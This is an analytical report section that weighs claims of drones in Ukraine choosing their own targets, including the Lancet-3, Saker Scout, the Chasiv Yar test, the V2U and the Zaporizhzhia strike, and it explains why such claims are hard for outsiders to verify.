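There is no confirmed case in Ukraine of a drone attacking by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The VGI-9 doesn't qualify, because a pilot who adjusts its course after lock-on has already chosen the target. The sentry drones described by the company The Fourth Law come closer. They would sit in front of a trench, scan the sky and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones. In early 2025 they were the last stage of the company's plans, not a product.

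Long-range strikes come nearest. In early 2025 the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that people mainly steered the final approach. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Ukraine's defense ministry was describing long-range drones that an operator flies to a designated area, where onboard systems take over navigation and "targeting."

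"Targeting" could mean finding a particular refinery that planners chose beforehand, or searching the area for anything worth hitting. The first reading fits better with Ukraine's stated practice. In October 2025 DroneXL reported that Ukraine would not let deep-strike drones select their own targets, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities. It is also unclear whether the operator can still call off the attack after the handover.

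### Pilots, cables and the remaining share

Scharre and Pettyjohn's best reply is that people still fly most of the drones. At the May 2025 CSIS event, Bendett said there was "almost always" at least one operator behind each drone. He saw growing evidence of lock-on in Russian drones too, but the operator still had to approve the target.

Bondar said at the event that fiber-optic cable is a much simpler answer to jamming than AI. It gives the pilot a clear picture all the way to impact, and manufacturers claim ranges of 40 to 50 kilometers. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive, and the pilot needs as much skill as before. Even so, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that both sides had struggled with AI drones and expanded their fiber-optic fleets instead.

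The expansion continued in 2026. By April 21, Ukraine had delivered 92 percent as many fiber-optic drones as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). At that pace, deliveries for the year would be about triple the 2025 total. Ukraine would have less reason to buy so many cable-guided drones if it trusted lock-on to defeat jamming everywhere.

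The latest figure for drones as a whole is higher still. In September 2026 Fedorov, by then out of office, said that drones account for more than 95 percent of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This figure covers drones of every kind, so it does not measure AI use, and no comparable figure exists for lock-on.

That gap weakens the reply. At the hit rates CSIS gives, lock-on drones would score half of all hits once they made up one in six drones. At Kirichenko's rates, which show a smaller advantage for lock-on, they would need to make up about one in three. Pilots could therefore be flying most of Ukraine's drones to impact while a minority with lock-on did most of the damage. Outsiders would need to know both the share of drones with lock-on and the hit rates to tell whether this is happening.

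It is also unsettled how much the software has helped Ukraine overall. Defense One (2026) argued in June that several long-term trends had turned in Ukraine's favor, and that the core reason was its focus on AI and robotics. Its examples included supply robots that people fully control, so part of the credit belongs to remote control. A commentator in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, agreed that better use of drones had helped but gave much more of the credit to how Ukraine now combines drones with infantry and artillery.

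## Reports of drones that chose their own targets

Since 2023, manufacturers, officials and journalists have described drones in Ukraine that went beyond lock-on and chose their own targets. If those accounts are right, Scharre and Pettyjohn's assessment is out of date. Useful questions about each account are who made the claim, what they stood to gain, which of the five jobs in an attack the software did, what evidence anyone showed, and whether someone independent checked it.

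### Russia's Lancet-3

The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero advertised its Lancet-3 attack drone as able to identify and attack targets by itself. ZALA has ties to the Kalashnikov arms group and supplies the Russian military, so it had an interest in making the claim. In her 2024 report for CNAS, Pettyjohn called the claim "unverified," and her account of how crews used the drone gives reason to doubt it. Crews usually launched a Lancet only after an unarmed reconnaissance drone had found the target. Russia also reportedly gave the Lancet to its most skilled operators, whose skill would be wasted if the drone could find and attack targets by itself. Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that Russian industry often makes "pretty outlandish claims," especially about autonomous systems.

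CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the software in more detail. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that late in an attack he can switch on a feature called "Ira," which "takes over and does the job." CSIS traced the name to IRRA, a program that ZALA's civilian drones use to spot wildfires and faults in energy infrastructure. The crew on the ground still selects the target and sends the Lancet its coordinates and picture. On this evidence, the Lancet is a lock-on drone, because a person chooses the target, although the software steers to impact and may help to find and identify targets.

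A person may sometimes steer the Lancet all the way to its target. ZALA, which makes the drone, said Lancets had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought an operator had steered even the final approach.

### Ukraine's Saker Scout

Saker, a Ukrainian company founded shortly before the invasion, originally intended its software for civilian work such as monitoring crops. Its Scout quadcopter can carry three kilograms of explosive up to 12 kilometers and reportedly recognizes 64 types of military object. In 2023 the company said it was using the drone's autonomous mode on a "small scale." According to The Decoder, New Scientist called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot," but the confirmation came from the manufacturer. The drone was said to attack equipment such as tanks rather than people, and nobody confirmed any casualties.

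Ukraine's defense ministry approved the Scout for combat that September. According to Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat*, the ministry described a reconnaissance drone whose software detects targets, even camouflaged ones, and passes on their coordinates so that FPV drones can attack them. With such a system, a person could still decide whether to attack. But Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* listed two autonomous modes for the Scout, so the ministry's approval is not enough to determine how crews used it.

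Pettyjohn and Scharre reacted differently, nine days apart. Pettyjohn said a Scout that worked as promised could find and kill a target "without a human intervening," but that she was "definitely on the skeptical side." Scharre acknowledged that the attacks were unverified, then began his next paragraph by saying "the deployment of Saker's drone" showed that time to regulate was running out.

Scharre could defend the word "deployment," since the ministry had approved the drone. But a drone with an autonomous mode can be sent to the front without anyone using that mode, and later in the article he wrote that autonomous weapons "have not yet been fully developed." His case for regulation doesn't depend on Saker's claim, because it needs only the technology to exist. Still, a reader could easily have concluded that such a weapon was in service, when the only evidence was the company's word.

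### The "Terminator mode" test near Chasiv Yar

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist published a much bigger claim in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that around mid-2024 Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters set to "Terminator mode" to the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. He told the magazine this at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

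Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes Kokhanovskyy as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone startup. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), so publicity about drones that work without pilots is useful to him. But the story contradicts his own government's stated policy, which makes it an odd advertisement and therefore slightly more credible.

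People chose the area and when to launch the drones. Once the drones switched modes, they had no video feed or other link, and their software searched the area and attacked what it found. The drones would be autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition.

It is less clear how much the software did to identify targets. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Taken literally, this means the drones did not need to tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian from a Ukrainian, because the people who launched them had assumed that anyone in the area was an enemy. The software's task was then much easier than the recognition problem Pettyjohn had in mind when she doubted such drones would work. Attacking anyone in the area also makes the drones the kind of weapon Scharre most wants to ban, one that targets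 people.

The public evidence is Kokhanovskyy's account. The drones reportedly killed at least two soldiers, but they sent back no video, so that count must come from another source, such as a separate drone watching from above. His company has not repeated the test in two years, which is surprising if the drones worked as well as he suggests. The reason could be government policy or disappointing results.

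Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. Mako adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That can't be right as he puts it, because Ukrainian units use lock-on, but he may mean that the software must not choose the target.

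Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defense minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation. No deaths from those attacks were known as of late August. Fedorov's statement and the official position can both be true because testing a system is different from fielding it, and the same reasoning would apply to Chasiv Yar.

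### The Hornet strikes of June 2026

In June 2026 Ukraine used Hornet drones against targets around Mariupol, on the land route from Russia to Crimea. In a Straits Times opinion column, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Cory Alpert called them "fully artificial intelligence-powered" and wrote that they worked "without human intervention." He has no evident stake in the drone's sales, but he cited no evidence from wreckage, software or witnesses to support the description.

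He wrote that people had "programmed" the drones "to lock on to targets," which suggests something more limited. Meduza reported two months later that machine vision had so far been used on a large scale only to lock on after an operator had chosen the target. People therefore most likely chose what the Hornets hit, though nobody has publicly established this for these strikes. The best reason for doubt is the Hornet's long range, because a pilot's radio link is hard to maintain over such distances.

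### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometers. The claim that it picks its own targets comes mainly from Ukrainian specialists and intelligence officers who took apart captured drones. Ukraine stands to gain from the claim, which helps it argue for tighter export controls because the drone's computer is an American-designed Nvidia Jetson Orin.

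The physical evidence is better than in any of the earlier cases. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, but those it intercepted in October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have steered them or approved their targets in flight. They reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely used program that finds and labels objects in pictures. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone.

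But a missing modem doesn't prove that the software chose a target. The drone might fly to preset coordinates, as most Shaheds do, and use its camera and computer only for navigation. The V2U's object-recognition program and the way the drones have behaved in flight suggest that they do more than this.

In the most striking example of that behavior, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS took this as evidence that the drones had selected targets and even made decisions as a group. But V2Us that came down one and two months later still had modems, so a person could have seen the vehicles on video and redirected the drones.

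CSIS also suggests that V2Us fly in groups of six or seven by recognizing marks painted on each other's wings, which would let them swarm without radio. It acknowledges that it inferred this from images. Its researchers interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and outside experts on the Russian military but worked only from open sources, so they could check the reasoning but had no way to test the drones.

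### The Zaporizhzhia gas station

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. On August 24, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators believed AI had chosen that drone's target and guided the drone to it. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model made of foam and plywood, rather than a V2U.

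The investigators found that the drone had cameras and a Jetson Orin computer but no antennas. About six drones had flown together, none of them transmitting. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so the investigators could see the stored terrain images that the drone used to stay on course. They also examined its code, which they said showed what kinds of targets it was trained to recognize and attack.

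According to The Insider, operators sent the drone to that gas station, and on the final approach its software looked for propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching one. If the Ukrainian account is right, the software chose an object, and the three people died because it then failed to steer the drone there. Headlines about an AI drone killing civilians are accurate about what killed them, but readers could infer that the drone selected people as targets, which nobody has alleged.

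Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the Nvidia module in each, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian experts interpreted the code, and they have an interest in exposing Russian conduct.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. However, CSIS had already linked the V2U drone to civilian casualties. Those casualties may have been injuries rather than deaths, or the experts may not accept that the V2U attacks were autonomous.

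| Case | Who made the claim, and their stake | What the software reportedly did | Evidence shown | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Advertising; sales | Was said to find and attack targets; in practice mostly steered to impact | Strike videos, an operator's interview | Two think tanks looked into it, and neither confirmed it |
| Saker Scout | Its maker; sales | Found, chose and attacked equipment in autonomous mode | The company's statement | None known |
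| Chasiv Yar test | A drone maker; publicity for his products | Found, chose and attacked targets in an area people had picked | His account, two years later | None known |
| Hornet | A newspaper columnist; no evident stake | Was said to do everything; probably steered to targets people had picked | None | None known |
| V2U | Ukrainian specialists and intelligence; support for export controls | Possibly all five jobs | Captured drones without modems, their computers and software | Outside analysts reviewed the findings but not the drones |
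| Zaporizhzhia strike | Ukrainian officials and investigators; support for export controls, exposure of Russian conduct | Flew to a gas station people had picked, chose an object there, failed to reach it | Computer, stored images and code | Reporters saw two similar drones |

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

A search in early December 2026 found no comment from Scharre or CNAS staff on any of the cases that became public in 2026. The sharpest disagreement is therefore between other writers. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS denied that anyone had fielded end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) wrote that such drones had already killed soldiers near Bakhmut and civilians in Zaporizhzhia. He was arguing for a treaty the week before the Geneva conference, and he treated Kokhanovskyy's story as established.

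Much of this gap comes from their different standards. By end-to-end autonomy, CSIS means that a person only sets the goal. The drone then works out a route, flies it without satellite navigation, locates and recognizes the target, and decides on the method of attack. The Pentagon's definition doesn't require the drone to plan or navigate, so a V2U that flew a route people had planned and then picked out a truck would meet that definition but not the CSIS one. The word "fielded" also matters, because a single trial with ten drones does not put a weapon into service. Everything Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports could therefore be true without contradicting CSIS.

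The Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to classify even under the Pentagon's definition. It would be semi-autonomous if operators chose the gas station and the software only decided which part of it to hit, like a missile that picks its own aim point. It would also be semi-autonomous if the tanks at one station count as a "specific target group," which they could. If it would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was an autonomous weapon. The public accounts fit the semi-autonomous classification somewhat better, because operators sent the drone to one place.

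Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." But an artillery crew firing at a fuel depot doesn't select individual victims either. His objection is stronger when applied to verification, since nobody could check what was beside the tanks when the drone arrived.

Other disagreements are about facts rather than definitions. It is still unknown whether the Chasiv Yar test happened as Kokhanovskyy described, and how often V2Us choose targets rather than fly to preset points. The V2U question matters more for judging the war, because Russia has used and modified the V2U over many months.

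### Why outsiders can rarely check

It is hard to tell from the outside of a drone whether a pilot or software picks its targets. All mass-produced Molniyas have a simple homing system that follows a shape after an operator locks on to it. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. The Zaporizhzhia drone came from the same family but had a more powerful computer and different software. "Terminator mode" was only a setting, and a drone with such a setting could wait for a pilot to choose a target on one flight and choose its own on the next.

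An ordinary FPV attack leaves video on the pilot's screen and perhaps a log on the ground. A drone without a link to a pilot leaves only what its own computer stored, which the warhead often destroys. Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers it impossible to verify what such drones saw or attacked, which is a little too strong, because some of the Russian drones failed to explode and investigators could open them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from drones that malfunctioned, and Russia could make even those harder to read by encrypting their computers.

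Readable code can show that a drone was able to recognize a propane tank, but not that it attacked one on a particular flight. To establish that, investigators would need a record of what the camera matched, when, and whether the match triggered the attack.

The side a drone attacks is usually the one that recovers its wreck. Ukraine holds the remains of V2Us and Molniyas and can show them to reporters, while anything left of Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters fell among Russian troops. Both governments also have reasons to publicize the other side's autonomous weapons and keep quiet about their own. It is therefore unsurprising that both cases with physical evidence involve Russian drones, and these cases do not show that Russia uses drones that choose their own targets more than Ukraine does.
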